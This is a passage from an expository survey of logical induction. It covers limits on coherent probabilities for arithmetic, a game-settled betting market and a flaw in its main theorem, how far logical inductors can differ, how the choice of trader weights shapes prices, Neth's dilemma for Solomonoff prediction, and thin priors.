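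The market therefore ends up certain that a true sentence is false. Only step 2 uses coherence, by requiring that G have a limit price of 0 if a sentence with a limit price of $1 implies "not G". A logical inductor can't give G a limit price of 0, since a theory that proves only truths doesn't refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski as showing that no computable method can become certain of all true Π₁ sentences in the limit, give every unrefuted sentence a positive limit, and satisfy even very weak coherence. They add that full coherence in the limit conflicts with certainty about true Π₁ sentences even without the condition on unrefuted sentences. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a distribution in 2013 that satisfies Gaifman's condition, so no algorithm can approximate it.

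### Is this a fault?

A logical inductor's limit prices are probabilities over all the models of its theory. These include nonstandard models, in which "every number" covers more than the ordinary numbers mathematicians mean by it. So if A says that no contradiction will ever turn up, reading P∞(A) as the probability that none will gives too low an estimate.

But the alternatives are worse. The forecaster that accepts every Π₁ sentence until it finds a counterexample has to reject G forever, while an inductor's limit price for A can be as close to $1 as one likes, provided it stays below $1. Someone who is convinced of A on other grounds can also add it as an axiom, which raises its limit price to $1, although the limit price of B stays below $1. The failure doesn't look like a defect of the trading criterion, since no computable method that is coherent in the limit avoids it.

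More troubling, Mercier and colleagues point out that no program can calculate a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic, even without Gaifman's condition. If one could, another program could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above 0. At least one choice always works, and a precise enough calculation eventually finds it. The accepted sentences would form a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that a program could decide, which the strengthened form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

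A program also cannot approach all the probabilities from below, because approaching the probability of "not A" from below means approaching that of A from above, and the two together would let it calculate the probability of A. At best, a program can compute estimates that converge to the probabilities, with no way to tell how close they are or whether they are too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities of this kind useless to finite beings.

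That complaint seems too harsh for theorems, because the forecaster reaches good prices before the proofs are found, and the proofs later confirm them. But it is hard to answer for an undecidable sentence. If the price of A is 90 cents today, its limit price could be 20 cents, and no proof will ever show whether either price was good.

### A market that settles sentences by playing a game

Perhaps the bets should pay out on something other than proofs, as in the market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) propose in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. "Bob will die" is verifiable, since events will confirm it if it is true, and "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable. The twin prime conjecture is neither, because no finite calculation could establish or refute it directly.

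Settling a sentence on day t by looking only at the numbers up to t can give the wrong answer every day. For example, "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false because there is no largest number, but it is true of the numbers up to t for every t, because x can be t.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead adapt a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The holder of a share defends the sentence against an opponent:

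- If the sentence begins "there is an x", the holder may name a finite set of numbers and exchange the share for one in "the rest holds for some x in this set".
- If it begins "for every x", the opponent may name a finite set, and the holder must accept a share in "the rest holds for every x in this set".
- When no such phrases are left, a calculation or an observation settles what remains, and the share pays $1 if it is true.

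For the twin prime conjecture, the opponent might name 1,000. The holder then searches for a larger pair and answers 1,019, since 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. The holder doesn't have to do anything to defend A. The opponent names some candidate proofs, none of them proves a contradiction, and the share pays $1.

The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and each can spend only its own money. They submit separate orders for each sentence, and their demand never rises with the price. This makes a clearing price easy to find without the fixed-point theorem that the logical induction algorithm relies on. A trader exploits the market if its cash is bounded below but not above, so the definition doesn't use plausible worlds.

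Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that no trader exploits the market's prices and that every price converges. Their main theorem states that the limit price of a sentence is $1 if the sentence is "constructively true", meaning that some computable strategy wins the game against every computable opponent. The limit price is $0 if the opponent has such a strategy.

However, the theorem can't be correct as stated, because a program can calculate this market's prices. Let G now be about these prices. If G is true, its holder can answer any k and m by running the market until G costs less than 1/k dollars. This strategy always wins, so the limit price should be $1, but G is true only if its price keeps falling towards 0. If G is false, a holder of "not G" wins by naming the right k and m. The limit price of G should then be 0, which would make G true.

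The gap is the proof's assumption that a buyer with a winning strategy gets paid. The rules allow a player to pass while it works out a move, so an opponent can pass forever and leave the buyer's money tied up. A deadline wouldn't solve this, because a player honestly searching for a move can take arbitrarily long. A better rule for falsifiable claims, mentioned in the paper's introduction, is that the share pays $1 at once and the holder returns the dollar if a counterexample appears. Under that rule, a buyer of A at 90 cents is immediately 10 cents ahead and never has to give anything back.

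Even if the theorem could be repaired, the market would follow a different standard from a logical inductor. Consider "for every program there is a t such that the program halts within t steps or never halts". This is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, so every logical inductor's price for it converges to $1. But the holder has no computable winning strategy in the game, because naming a large enough t for whichever program the opponent chose would solve the halting problem. The opponent has no winning strategy either, since for any program it names, some holder has a large enough t written into its own program. The theorem about constructive truth therefore does not determine this sentence's price. Conversely, the natural price for A in the game is $1, while its price in a logical inductor converges to a limit strictly below $1.

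Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh criticise logical induction for ignoring the relationship between "ψ(x)" and "there is an x such that ψ(x)". This is only partly fair, because arithmetic proves that ψ(3) implies "there is an x such that ψ(x)", and an inductor's limit prices respect that implication. The limit prices don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the limit prices in their own market can't satisfy it in general either. Their other main criticism is that logical induction takes a theory as given and can't explain why anyone should trust its axioms. In their market, a theory would come to be trusted only if the traders who relied on it made money.

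## How far two logical inductors can differ

The criterion does not determine the limit prices of undecidable sentences, and it sometimes allows several prices for sentences about the forecaster itself. Two logical inductors that work from the same list of proofs can also disagree about ordinary theorems on any given day, and one can learn them much sooner than the other.

### No price on any named day

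The theorem behind the ruined day 23, which Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations, covers any finite number of days. If you replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with any others that a program can compute, such as $0 for every theorem and $1 for every sentence that the theory refutes, the result is still a logical inductor. Every finite record of prices, however bad, is therefore the beginning of some logical inductor, so nobody can tell from such a record whether a forecaster is one.

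A logical inductor can also use one inductor's prices for the first million days and another's from then on, but it cannot switch back and forth forever. Suppose two inductors' prices for the extra symbol b₁ converge to 20 and 80 cents. If a market uses them on alternate days, a trader can buy a share at about 20 cents, sell it the next day at about 80, and repeat this forever.

Even tiny errors can make a market exploitable if they never stop. For example, if someone lowered the price of "1 = 1" to 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on every day n, a trader could exploit the market by buying more shares each day.

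### Does this make the criterion empty?

The criterion places no condition on a forecaster's behavior over any finite number of days, and every actual run is finite. *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* compares the algorithm to searching for the root of an equation by going through all the rational numbers. That method also converges, but nobody would recommend it.

Consistency in statistics has the same weakness. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows. An estimator of average height that gives 7 metres for any sample of up to a billion people, and the sample average for larger ones, is consistent but useless. Statisticians still care about consistency because an inconsistent estimator can stay wrong however much data it gets. They choose among consistent estimators by other standards, such as the size of the error on realistic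 samples.

Kosoy defends logical induction in much the same way. She cites a classic paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions, which shows that, under certain conditions, Bayesians who start from different probabilities come to make nearly the same forecasts as they see more data. Hundreds of later papers cite it even though it doesn't analyse how long this takes. She agrees that resisting every trader in the long run is too weak a property on its own, but expects the algorithm to have stronger ones. The root-finding method obviously converges, whereas proving that a single market can resist every efficient trader takes real work. She also considers the root-finding method more contrived, though she admits that this is a matter of taste.

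Kosoy's comparison with machine learning is less convincing. For neural networks of a fixed size, choosing the network with the fewest errors on the data provably works, given enough data. Finding that network is computationally intractable, so practitioners adjust a network step by step, and nobody fully understands why this succeeds. Kosoy hopes that logical induction will also turn out to have efficient relatives. But for networks, one can calculate how many examples are enough to get a good result with any chosen probability below 1, while no program can calculate how many days a logical inductor needs.

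The analogy with consistency also has a weak point, because many fast estimators are consistent, but no market with prices computable in polynomial time is a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. A practical forecaster therefore can't meet the criterion even as a minimum standard. The critic allowed that the criterion might serve as a sanity check, but worried that a fast forecaster might need to fail in exactly the ways it forbids. At best, a practical forecaster could meet a version of the criterion with weaker traders.

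### Stronger inductors

The trading firm's list can also be longer than the test requires. Let f be any computable function with f(n) at least n, and let the list contain every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n). The list still includes every polynomial-time trader, so the resulting market is a logical inductor in the ordinary sense. If f(n) is 10ⁿ, for example, the list includes the slow trader that calculates the 10ⁿth digit of π before betting on it.

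No inductor over Peano arithmetic is the strongest, because for any inductor, a trader with enough time to run its program can exploit that inductor. Another inductor can be built that includes this trader on its list of traders to guard against, but an even slower trader can exploit the new inductor.

Running an ordinary inductor faster can also make it stronger. Even exponential-time traders cannot exploit a market whose prices on day n are the ordinary inductor's prices for day 2^(2ⁿ). On day 5, for example, the faster market uses the ordinary inductor's prices for day 4,294,967,296. Both markets have the same limit prices, so they differ only in how soon they approach them.

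However, in the theorem, the list of proofs speeds up by the same amount. If the list keeps its original pace, the sped-up market fails the test, even against polynomial-time traders, because its prices are too far ahead of the proofs.

Let Zₙ be the false sentence "1 + 1 + … + 1 = 0" with n ones, and let Dₙ contain the theorems with proofs of at most n characters.

1. Zₙ is more than n characters long, so no sentence in Dₙ mentions it. It is therefore true in some plausible world on day n.
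2. For large n, the list has refuted Zₙ by day 2^(2ⁿ). A trader in the ordinary market could sell 2^(2ⁿ) shares of it on that day without risk. Since this trader's total gains must be finite, the ordinary inductor's price for Zₙ on that day is at most C/2^(2ⁿ) dollars, for some fixed C.
3. The sped-up market uses this price on day n. A trader there can buy n shares of Zₙ on every day n and spend only a limited amount in total.
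4. On day n, the n new shares are worth n dollars in the plausible world where Zₙ is true. The trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not, so it exploits the market.

Every one of these shares turns out to be worthless, so the trader never collects anything, but the definition values its holdings in worlds that the list hasn't ruled out yet. In an ordinary inductor, the price of Zₙ on day n also approaches $0, but it must fall slowly enough that buying n shares on each day n would cost an unlimited amount in total.

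### The average of two inductors

Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on logical induction, asked whether the average of two inductors over the same deductive process is always an inductor. Garrabrant shows in *the set of logical inductors is not convex* that it isn't. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

Garrabrant starts with any logical inductor P over Peano arithmetic and its liar sentences Xₙ, where Xₙ is true exactly when P's price for it on day n is below 50 cents. That price approaches 50 cents as n grows. Suppose P's program takes f(n) steps to calculate the price, which settles whether Xₙ is true. Garrabrant then builds a stronger inductor P′ whose list of traders includes all those that run in time polynomial in f(n). Some of these traders can calculate whether Xₙ is true before betting on it, so its price in P′ has to approach $1 when Xₙ is true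 and $0 when it is false.

For large n, the prices on day n are close to these:

| | Price in P | Price in P′ | Average | Best trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xₙ true | $0.50 | $1 | $0.75 | Buy | $0.25 |
| Xₙ false | $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | Sell | $0.25 |

A trader in the average market buys a share in a sentence when its price is near 75 cents or sells one when its price is near 25 cents. It then waits for the deductive process to settle that sentence before trading again. In the long run it gains about 25 cents per cycle and never has more than about 75 cents at risk, so it exploits the average market.

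The trader's orders can be continuous if they change gradually as the price moves between 30 and 70 cents. From some day on, the price of Xₙ on day n is always outside this range, so the trader trades a whole share each time.

The trader doesn't have to run P's program, which could take far longer than polynomial time. P′ has in effect already done this work, and the average price reveals the answer. But the average doesn't fully reflect the answer, because P pulls it back towards 50 cents. The average is also badly calibrated, since nearly all the sentences Xₙ that it prices around 75 cents are true.

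A trader can still exploit the average if the weights are unequal. If P′ has a weight of 1%, the average is near 50.5 cents when Xₙ is true and near 49.5 cents when it is false. A trader with a steeper ramp can tell these prices apart and gains about 49.5 cents a share. If P′ has a weight of 99%, the trader gains only about half a cent a share, but it can repeat this forever.

This proof needs two inductors of very different strength. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether averages are safe if the two markets "can see each other", meaning that neither can be exploited even by traders who also know the other's prices. This condition isn't obviously enough. A trader's worth against the average is the average of what the same orders would be worth in the two markets separately. The orders could have unlimited losses and unlimited gains in each market, and so exploit neither. But if gains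 in one market always made up for losses in the other, the average worth could still be bounded below and unbounded above.

### Averages of limit prices

The two inductors in Garrabrant's proof have the same limit price for every Xₙ, because the deductive process eventually proves or disproves each one. His proof therefore doesn't determine whether the average of two inductors' *limit* prices is always the limit of some inductor's prices.

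A counting argument in the discussion of the post shows that not every weighted average of two logical inductors' limit prices is itself the limit of an inductor. Every logical inductor has a program, and all programs can be listed in a single sequence, so there are only countably many inductors and at most countably many sets of limit prices. Now take two inductors with limit prices of 20 and 80 cents for b₁. If w is the weight of the second, the weighted average gives b₁ a price of 20 + 60w cents. This price can be any real number between 20 and 80, depending on w, so there are uncountably many weighted averages. Nearly all of them are therefore not the limits of any inductor.

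If two sets of limit prices obey the probability axioms, so does any weighted average of them. If both satisfy the Occam bounds and dominate the universal semimeasure, the average does too, with smaller constants. So these properties don't single out the limits of logical inductors.

The argument depends on weights that no program can compute, since only countably many weights are computable. The discussion leaves open whether a rational or computable weighted average of two inductors' limits is always the limit of an inductor.

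### A market that starts at the end

One might expect an inductor's limit prices to be its best. If someone could publish them on day 1 and never change them, would an efficient trader exploit them? The limit prices are not computable, so this would not be a market by the definition, but the question still makes sense.

The sentences Zₙ show that a trader could exploit a market that used the limit prices from the start, at least with the standard list of proofs. The limit price of each Zₙ is exactly $0, so on day n a trader can buy n shares of it for nothing while it is still true in some plausible world.

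That trader relies on the gap between the limit prices and a slow list of proofs. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* gives a more general argument, which applies to any prices that never change and uses sentences that no proof will ever settle. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can exploit the inconsistency every day. If they are coherent, the argument uses the extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each of which represents a bit. The first m bits can form 2ᵐ different strings, whose prices add up to $1, so at least one string costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars.

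The trader goes through all the strings in order of length, one a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and buys a dollar's worth of the next string, or a very large number of shares if the string is free. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it is never more than $1 behind. From day 1,023 to day 2,046, it goes through all the ten-bit strings, at least one of which costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader holds that string, it has at least 1,024 shares and is at least $1,023 ahead in a plausible world. These gains grow without limit as the strings get longer.

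These gains can all occur in a single world. Consider the infinite sequence that takes the cheaper value of the first bit, then the cheaper value of the next bit, and so on. Its first m bits never cost more than 1/2ᵐ dollars. In the world where the bits take these values, the trader is $1 behind on most days and briefly far ahead each time it holds the string that matches the sequence.

A real inductor's prices change from day to day, so the trader isn't guaranteed to get its dollar back. *No Constant Distribution* therefore suggests that the criterion constrains how prices move towards their limit rather than the limit itself. The paper also argues that the criterion is too strong.

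In later discussions, some readers found this result troubling, because a reasoner's final opinions should be at least as good as its earlier ones. Others found it puzzling but far from a serious objection, since logical inductors do trust their own later prices more than their present ones. These examples support the criticism that the definition is too strict, because the buyer of Zₙ ends up with nothing, and the buyer of strings gets rich only for a day at a time, in a world to which the prices give probability 0.

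### Weaker versions of the test

*No Constant Distribution* proposes two ways to make exploitation harder. One is to require that the worlds in which the trader's gains are unlimited have positive total probability under some suitable distribution. This excludes the buyer of strings. If the constant prices are an inductor's limit prices, no program can list the bits of the sequence on which this buyer makes unlimited gains. For any sequence that a program can list, the limit price of the first n bits stays above some fixed positive number as n grows, whereas for the buyer's sequence it falls to 0.

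The other proposal is to require that the trader's worth in some world grow towards infinity and stay high, instead of reaching ever-higher peaks between losses. A commenter argued that constant prices fail this version too. A trader can buy one share of the first bit of the cheap sequence, one share of its first two bits, and so on. These shares cost at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a dollar and so on, for a total of at most $1. If the whole sequence is true, every share pays, and the trader's worth rises without limit and never falls back.

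A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, but choosing the cheaper of two bits requires a jump when their prices are almost equal. In the commenter's version, the trader builds a list of sentences and buys shares in the conjunction of the first n. If a sharper test later shows that one of these conjunctions is too expensive, the trader sells the shares it has bought from that conjunction onward, at the unchanged price, and tries another sentence. This is only a sketch, but the commenter thought that making the orders continuous would be routine.

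The same commenter corrected a detail in how the post builds its strings for theories without extra symbols. The post uses statements about consistency, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and "Peano arithmetic with that statement added is consistent". Some of these strings contradict themselves, because the second statement implies the first. The commenter suggests using sentences that refer to their own probabilities instead.

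Constant prices, such as the limit prices of a logical inductor, can pass a different criterion, which is unpublished. Roughly, a trader exploits the market under this criterion only if it actually makes money, and holding shares that would be valuable in less and less probable worlds is not enough. The only accounts of the criterion are informal comments by one of the people who worked on it, who credits Eisenstat with most of the proof. Readers later asked for a written version, but there was none, so nobody outside the group can check the definition or the accompanying theorem.

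### One program for every list of proofs

That theorem concerns forecasters that have to work for every deductive process. The original criterion judges a market against one particular process, so a market can have that process's answers built in. For example, if the process announces one bit a day and every bit is a 1, a market can price every bit at $1 from the start and be right every time without learning anything from the announcements.

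This market fails the original test because, on day n, a trader can get n shares of "the next bit is 0" for free, and those shares still pay out in some plausible world. It should pass the weaker criterion as informally described, because the trader never collects.

The universal criterion removes such cases by testing a program instead of a single series of prices. Each day the program receives the sentences the deductive process has listed so far and sets prices. It passes if its prices form a logical inductor for every deductive process. A program that always prices every bit at $1 fails when the process lists every bit as zero, because traders can sell it sentences that the process has already refuted. The 2016 algorithm passes because its construction works for any deductive process and uses only the sentences listed so far.

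According to the unpublished theorem, a program that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every process. The person who described it did so from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. If it is right, weakening the criterion admits no new general methods of induction, only markets tailored to a particular process. The same person thinks the 2016 paper should have made the universal criterion its main definition, since logical induction is interesting only because one method works for every process.

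The universal criterion still leaves most of the freedom to choose prices. If someone takes a program that passes and replaces its day 23 prices with bad ones, it will still pass, because the change is harmless for each process separately. Using a longer list of traders in the 2016 algorithm also gives a program that passes for every process. The universal criterion excludes prices that depend on knowing the answers in advance, but a program that passes can still misprice any theorem on any chosen day, and how quickly it learns depends on its list of traders.

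## Choosing an inductor by weighting the traders

A Bayesian's forecasts depend on a prior, the probabilities she gives to hypotheses before she has any evidence. The 2016 algorithm's forecasts depend in a similar way on the weights it gives to traders. Very different sets of weights satisfy the criterion, so anyone who wants a single forecaster has to choose the weights on other grounds.

### What the algorithm leaves open

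Garrabrant and colleagues chose some details of the algorithm for convenience and left others unspecified. Their proof would work with many other choices:

| Choice | In the 2016 paper | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the traders | Unspecified | A list with every efficiently computable trader on it |
| Weight of trader k | 1/2ᵏ | A positive weight for every trader |
| Budgets | Every whole number of dollars, with weight 1/2ᵇ for a budget of b | Arbitrarily large budgets for each trader, and a finite total of weight times budget |
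| Day on which trader k joins | Day k | Some finite day |
| Order of the price search | Unspecified | A sequence that comes arbitrarily close to every table of prices |
| Gain allowed on day n | 1/2ⁿ dollars | Positive amounts with a finite sum |

The two traders that order 0.8 − p and 0.3 − p shares of a sentence show what the weights do. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, their orders cancel at 19/30, or about 63.3 cents. Exchanging the weights gives a combined order of

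¼(0.8 − p) + ½(0.3 − p) = 0.35 − 0.75p

This is zero at p = 7/15, or about 46.7 cents. The price falls by nearly 17 cents, although the traders follow the same rules and no new proof has arrived.

A Bayesian gets the same two figures by averaging a forecast of 80% and a forecast of 30%, with prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 or the other way round. For one kind of trader the likeness is exact. Suppose a trader with w dollars and a forecast of q orders

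w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares at price p, a rule that gamblers know as the Kelly criterion. If two such traders have $2 and $1, their orders cancel at the average of their forecasts weighted by their money, which is again 63.3 cents. If the sentence turns out true, each trader's money is multiplied by q/p. The first trader now has $2.53 and the second has $0.47, so the first holds 84% of the money. By Bayes's rule, 84% is also the new probability of the first hypothesis.

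The starting weights gradually lose their effect as bets are settled. Suppose these two traders bet on ten sentences in turn, and eight of the sentences are true. The next price is 79.9 cents if the first trader started with two thirds of the money, and 79.5 cents if it started with one third. But if nobody ever proves or refutes a sentence, no money changes hands, and the starting weights keep their influence.

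### Setting a limit price in advance

Someone who runs the algorithm can choose the limit price of an undecidable sentence A. To set it at 70 cents, they can give the firm an extra trader that has a weight of 1 and no budget. Every day this trader orders 0.7 − p shares of A, where p is A's price that day.

Let W₁ be this trader's worth in worlds where A is true, and W₀ its worth where A is false. A day's trade at price p changes 0.7 × W₁ + 0.3 × W₀ by (0.7 − p)², which is never negative. The firm is always less than $1 ahead, and its other traders together lose at most $2, so W₁ and W₀ both stay below $3. Two things follow:

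- The squares of the daily gaps between the price and 70 cents add up to less than 3. The gap must therefore shrink to zero, and the limit price is 70 cents.
- Since 0.7 × W₁ + 0.3 × W₀ is never negative and W₁ is below 3, W₀ is always above −7. Similarly, W₁ is always above −1.29. The extra trader loses less than $7 even without a budget, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the prices still works.

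Any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 0.7. If A might be decidable, the extra trader can stop trading when a proof or refutation arrives. The same method can set the limit prices of finitely many alternatives at once, such as the eight possible values of three unconstrained bits.

### The case for favouring simple traders

With a choice this wide, an obvious policy is to give simple traders more weight. People debated this policy under *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, where the critic, who signs as Rob, raised two objections about the weights.

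His main objection is that the guarantees hold for one trader at a time, so on any given day a market that passes the test may not have begun to respond to most of the patterns it will eventually learn.

Rob also finds the arbitrary order of the traders unsatisfying, because a list could begin with a quadrillion nonsensical traders and the market would still pass. He contrasts this with structural risk minimisation, a statistical method for deciding how complicated a model to fit. It sorts models into classes of increasing flexibility and penalises the more flexible ones, because a flexible model can fit the noise in a small sample. Going through the classes in another order would also eventually lead to the best one, but he thinks the order by flexibility is crucial in practice.

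Kosoy answered that structural risk minimisation works with any sequence of nested classes, and that the sequence always reflects someone's prior opinion. For example, if we want to fit a polynomial to some data and don't know what degree to use, the method finds a degree from the data. It does this well because most relationships we meet are smooth enough for a polynomial of low degree. For the same reason, she would give each trader a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program. This is computable as long as each program has a time limit. For a specialised forecaster, one could instead use knowledge of the subject to choose traders and weights.

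The formula for the weights can matter as much as the order of the list. The table compares the 2016 weights with weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which also add up to 1. For each formula, it shows the limit on the gains of a trader that is never down by $5 or more.

| Trader's place on the list | Limit with weights 1/2ᵏ | Limit with weights 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $192 | $192 |
| 10 | $98,304 | $10,560 |
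| 100 | About 10³² dollars | $969,600 |
| 1,000 | About 10³⁰³ dollars | About $96 million |

Kosoy's weights also fall slowly down a list of programs ordered by length. A 30-bit program could be around the billionth entry on such a list. Kosoy's formula gives it a weight of about one in a billion, while the 2016 formula would give it a weight with more than 300 million zeros after the decimal point.

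The participant who had pointed out the limits on traders' gains proposed much the same approach, setting each trader's initial wealth by its complexity so that the limits are lowest for the simplest traders. They also thought that resisting even a few traders is very useful, because one efficient trader can search for proofs in many ways and check a growing set of sentences for inconsistencies.

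These replies show that the order of the traders need not be arbitrary, but they do not answer Rob's further argument. If a firm stopped adding traders at some extremely large number, its market would fail the criterion, yet nobody alive would ever see its prices differ from those of the full algorithm. So if a simplicity weighting gave good prices within a lifetime, the criterion would not be the reason. Kosoy knew of no theorem about what weighting by program length would achieve.

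### Solomonoff's constant factor

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so weighting by simplicity requires choosing a language. Solomonoff's theory has the same problem but has a partial answer. Suppose a 100-bit translator lets computer U run programs written for computer V. Every program for V then has a version for U that is 100 bits longer, so U's mixture gives each string at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the probability that V's mixture gives it. With a translator in the other direction, each mixture dominates the other.

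Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains why defenders of the theory find this reassuring. On an oddly designed computer, the shortest program that starts by printing ten zeros might go on to print ones, so after ten zeros the corresponding mixture would predict a one. But by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions, two forecasters who give probability 0 to the same events almost surely come to agree as they see more data. Mixtures that dominate each other meet this condition.

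Nobody has proved anything similar for logical inductors. Kosoy said she had "no idea" whether different universal computers would give similar ones. One complication is that translating a program between computers changes its running time, and the traders have time limits. Another is that prices don't depend simply on weights. In Solomonoff's mixture, changing every weight by a factor of at most 2 changes each probability by a factor of at most 2. In a market, a small change of weights can have a large effect on sentences about the market's own prices. Swapping two traders' weights of 0.6 and 0.4 moved the long-run price of such sentences from 90 to 10 cents.

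### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's mixture is not computable, and its defenders reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that this reply undermines their other reply, which appeals to convergence, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

His argument rests on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable forecaster, the construction gives an infinite sequence of bits that starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if the forecaster gives 1 a probability below 50% at that point, and 0 otherwise. A program can produce the sequence, because it can run the forecaster. But after the first bit the forecaster never gives the actual next bit a probability above 50%, so it gives the whole sequence probability 0.

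Two simple forecasters show how this can lead to lasting disagreement. Each gives 90% of its probability to a fair coin and 10% to one particular sequence:

| Forecaster | Sequence with probability 10% | Sequence from Putnam's construction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |

Each gives probability 0 to a sequence to which the other gives substantial probability. Suppose the bits are all 0. After twenty of them, A gives probability 99.999% to every later bit being 0. B's special sequence has been ruled out, so B now predicts as if the bits were fair coin flips and gives the same claim probability 0. Further 0s only increase their disagreement. Neth cites a more general theorem of Nielsen and Stewart. If one forecaster gives positive probability to something that another gives probability 0, the first must also give positive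 probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

Allowing only approximations that give probability 0 to the same events would conflict with the aim of Solomonoff's theory, which was to be able to learn any computable pattern. By Putnam's construction, all of these approximations would rule out the same computable sequence from the start. A defender might instead say that the uncomputable mixture is her real prior and that she only calculates with the approximations, but Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior.

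Limits on running time cause a similar problem. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* considers predictors that may take up to some multiple of 2ⁿ steps on question n. For any such predictor, there are questions on which it does no better than guessing, while a rival with the same kind of time limit calculates the answers. The rival is on average twice as likely to get each of these questions right, so after enough of them its probability of having made no mistakes exceeds any chosen multiple of the first predictor's. The post leaves open whether a predictor with more time could dominate all the predictors in a smaller class.

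### Do universal inductors dominate each other?

A universal inductor is a logical inductor over strings of bits, with no axioms, whose prices form a probability distribution every day. These daily distributions are computable, so Putnam's construction applies to them. In one standard construction of a universal inductor, each day's distribution gives probability 0 to every infinite sequence, because it treats all bits beyond the furthest one any trader has mentioned as fair coin tosses.

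The limit distribution, however, gives every computable sequence a positive probability, because it dominates the universal semimeasure. An inductor can make computable forecasts that converge to such a limit because it keeps revising its prior as it calculates, whereas Neth's forecasters have fixed priors and only condition them on data. The limit can't be computable, so extra traders cannot make all the limit prices match a computable distribution.

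So the limits are the natural counterparts of Solomonoff's mixtures. In 2016 Garrabrant asked whether the limits P∞ and P′∞ of any two universal inductors dominate each other. That is, must there be a positive constant C such that, for every string σ,

P′∞(σ) ≥ C × P∞(σ)

and likewise with the two inductors exchanged? The question appears to be still open. An answer would also settle the matter for logical inductors over any given theory, since the two questions are equivalent.

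The proof that inductors dominate Solomonoff's mixture M doesn't carry over to comparisons between two inductors. It relies on estimates of M that never fall, so a string that is cheap relative to the current estimate stays cheap relative to later ones. An inductor's prices can fall, so a trader that compared one inductor's prices with another's could spend its money on a string that the second inductor priced highly, only for that price to collapse.

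If the answer is yes, the limits of any two universal inductors will almost surely come to agree as one conditions them on more bits. They could still come to agree if the answer is no, because the merging theorem requires only that they give probability 0 to the same events. Two distributions can do this even if no constant factor relates them.

### Two ways to narrow the choice

Once each sentence has its own bit, we can condition a single universal inductor on the theorems of any theory, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, to get a logical inductor over that theory without choosing new weights.

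Since each day's prices form a probability distribution, this approach also rules out some bad forecasts, such as a price of $0 for both A and "not A". But it still depends on the original choice of weights and on which bit stands for which sentence. A pattern that is simple under one numbering of the sentences may be complicated under another.

Another approach is to demand an extra property. Garrabrant asked for a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic that trusts its own limit. For every sentence A, Peano arithmetic should prove that the price of A has a limit between 0 and 1. The market's expected value for that limit should also approach the current price:

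Eₙ("P∞(A)") − Pₙ(A) → 0

The version that sets every price to 0 if a contradiction appears meets the first condition but not the second. A commenter proposed instead that if the list of proofs ever becomes contradictory, the deductive process should stop listing theorems and from then on add the first sentence, in some fixed order, that is logically compatible with what it had listed before. Peano arithmetic can then prove that the process never contradicts itself, and therefore that the prices converge.

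The commenter first believed that this was enough, assuming that for all but finitely many days, Peano arithmetic proves that the current price is already close to its limit. But whether a price is close to its limit depends on the prices on every later day, so it can be true without being provable. The commenter later marked this step as false and suspected that the construction fails, so we don't know whether an inductor with this property exists. Even if one does, the condition only compares an inductor's expectations with its own prices, and it doesn't obviously favour any particular probability for an undecidable sentence.

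### Thin priors and untrustworthy early prices

Even if the weights are treated as a fixed prior, it is hard to keep track of what the inductor learns, because much of the learning happens inside the traders' programs. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, considers a universal inductor conditioned on enough axioms of Peano arithmetic to define π. On day 10, the conditional probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 0 is at best about 50%. By day 10¹⁰⁰ it is close to 0 or 1. The axioms are the same on both days, and the probability changes only because traders have calculated the digit. After that, one can't get a sensible answer by asking what probabilities the inductor would have assigned if the digit had been different.

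This affects decisions in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, you receive $10,000, provided that you would have paid $100 had it landed tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After seeing tails, you can only lose by paying. An agent that always acts on its latest probabilities would therefore want to bind its later self in advance. An agent can avoid this conflict by judging every plan by the probabilities it had before the toss.

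If a remote digit of π replaces the coin, the agent needs probabilities from before anyone calculated the digit. An inductor's later prices may already reflect the digit, and its early prices, which don't, are too crude to predict the results of the agent's plans. Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" prior between these extremes. It would contain enough information to compare plans and could take account of calculations, but it wouldn't absorb further logical facts merely because someone computed the prior more precisely. He admits that a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement, in which case no one could find it by mathematics alone.

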